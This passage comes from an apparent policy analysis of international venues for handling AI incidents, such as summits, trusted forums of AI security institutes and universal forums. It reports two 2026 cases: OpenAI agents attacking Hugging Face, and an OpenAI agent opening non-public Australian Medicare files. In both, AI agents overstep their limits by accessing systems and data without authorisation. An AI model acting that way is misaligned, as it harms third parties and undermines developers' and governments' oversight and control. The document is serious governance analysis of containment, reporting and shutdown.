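The researchers recommend drafting agreements in advance. For example, the United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on HFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, years before countries were ready to accept it in 2016. Governments could do the same for AI by settling the purpose, main duties and wording now and leaving disputes over enforcement and cost until later. If they wrote the agreement in separate parts, they could adopt the part on stolen models without first resolving a dispute about biological weapons.

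AI security institutes would need a formal role in emergencies and money to carry it out. Each government would define in advance the conditions that trigger its emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system. Courts would limit these powers to prevent misuse. Chatham House also wants developers to build systems that can be paused or shut down, and officials to practise their decisions in exercises.

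It recommends that governments communicate through private channels, both between decision-makers and between technical experts. Consensus-based meetings are too slow for an emergency, but they can establish the shared vocabulary officials will need in one. It also proposes allied rapid-response teams to help diagnose and contain attacks, as international medical teams do in an outbreak. These teams would most likely be based in the network of AI security institutes.

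This is sensible for allies, but it leaves two gaps. China does not belong to the network, so the teams would need the planned US–China channel to reach Beijing. Most of the institutes also cannot order a developer to hand over its records. Without that power, a response team might have to advise a hospital on how to defend itself while the developer responsible was still deciding what to disclose.

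Events since March give Chatham House's argument some support. The Hugging Face attack got leaders' attention, but they had no draft agreement to sign, and the Paris Call in November said only that it would be valuable to explore a mechanism for incidents. The attack was a weak test of the argument, though, because its limited damage gave governments less reason to accept binding duties than a disaster would.

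### Two incidents and three venues

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

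The second case took much longer to become known. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and The Straits Times.

We can only infer what each venue could have done about these incidents, because no AI forum in 2026 had officers on duty or a rule requiring members to report incidents. The table assumes a trusted forum with both, and a universal forum with a permanent staff and a contact in every country. Time is counted from when somebody notices the problem.

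| Time | Annual summit | Trusted forum | Universal forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | Nothing | Ask each member's developers to check their test agents, and warn likely targets | Send every contact a short warning without technical details |
| Within a month | Little, unless leaders call a special meeting | Compare records, test similar agents, and share a fix | Help countries without response teams, and collect reports of similar cases |
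| Within a year | Adopt a reporting deadline, and have leaders promise to write it into law | Tighten containment rules, and check that members apply them | Agree on a definition of an incident, and hear from countries that suffered harm |

The next summit after the Hugging Face attack was eleven months away. If summits are sixteen months apart, as New Delhi and Geneva are, an incident at a random time would come an average of eight months before the next one. Leaders can meet sooner if they are alarmed enough, as they did in Paris four months after the attack. But a special meeting still takes weeks to arrange, and attackers can do a lot in that time.

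In July, the trusted forum would have been most useful for finding out whether any developer had lost track of its agents. Once Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, the American member could have asked its counterparts to check, and OpenAI would then have had a reason to search its records before 20 July. The US government could have asked OpenAI without the forum, since both companies operate in the United States. The forum would have added more if the agents had come from another country, or if the victims had been spread across several.

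The universal forum would have been slower to investigate but better at reaching users. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, and many work in countries unlikely to belong to any trusted forum. Its warning would have had to leave out how the attack worked, because someone among 193 governments might use the details.

If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of learning about the Medicare breach, the government would have heard between 7 and 37 days earlier, depending on when in August the company found out. But the breach had already gone unnoticed for at least a month, which better records of what the agent was doing might have shortened but a reporting deadline could not.

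Australia also did not need a forum to hear from OpenAI. A legal duty on the company to tell the victim directly would have been simpler and probably faster. Suppose a warning must go from the developer to its government, then to a forum, and then to the affected country, and each step has a 90 percent chance of happening on time. The warning then arrives on time in only about 73 percent of cases. A forum becomes useful after the first warning, when other countries need to check whether the same kind of agent has opened their health records.

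If the files had belonged to a country outside the trusted forum, the forum's members would have had no duty to say anything. This is the strongest reason to keep a contact list open to every state. A shared directory would also be simpler than separate arrangements between every pair of the UN's 193 members, since it needs 193 entries rather than 18,528 agreements.

### Matching tasks to venues

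For most tasks, the right venue depends on whether the task involves secrets and whether somebody has to act within hours. Thresholds and standards involve few secrets and little urgency, so a small group can draft them and a larger one can change and adopt them. Some drafting groups already exist. For example, the expert panel that advises the chair of the *International AI Safety Report* has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and Kenya, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy, so governments would still have to choose the threshold. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a research meeting in May, lists participants from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute, among others, so that process is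 another place to work out definitions with Chinese experts.

Verification is the hardest task to assign. A trusted forum has the expertise, but its members cannot enter a laboratory without the consent of the host country's government. National regulators can enter if the law lets them, but they may be lenient with companies their own country depends on. The best available arrangement is probably for regulators to check developers and for other countries to check the regulators, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for money laundering. This would work only if the United States and China each accepted some outside review.

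Governments also need developers' help during an attack. In August 2026, technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to strengthen channels for sharing threat information, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also wrote that developers should give defenders access to their most capable models during major cyber incidents. A forum could turn that suggestion into a rule by agreeing beforehand which defenders qualify and who at each company can approve access at night.

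Dividing the work among venues would strain small countries, which struggled to staff two parallel UN processes on cybersecurity and would find six harder. A government that wants to delay could also say in each venue that the matter belongs in another. To limit both problems, the forums could share one definition of an incident and one list of contacts, and each summit could ask governments to report publicly on what they had done since the last one.

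| Task | Main venue | Reason | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information and test results | Trusted forum of AI security institutes, with public summaries for everyone else | Each extra member raises the risk of a leak, and few countries can offer findings in return | The United States withholds findings about unreleased models |
| Setting danger thresholds | A small mixed group drafts them, and a broad summit adopts them by a fixed date | The text can be public, needs American and Chinese support, and benefits from a deadline | Governments agree on a threshold but attach no consequence to crossing it |
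| Writing containment standards | A standing technical body with members from every region, whose standards national laws enforce | Standards need frequent revision and have to cover developers in many countries | Leading developers write rules that suit themselves |
| Incident notification | A universal directory and a common definition, with private channels for sensitive details | Any country can be a victim, but not every country should learn how an attack worked | Developers do not tell anyone, so governments have nothing to pass on |
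| Verification | National regulators and independent auditors, with reviews by other countries | Only national law can force a company to open its doors | A government protects its own developers or refuses outside review |
| Managing an incident | Duty officers from the affected countries and the developer, using trusted channels and the US–China channel | Officials have hours to act, and only the developer can shut down a closed model | Nobody has agreed beforehand who can order a shutdown |
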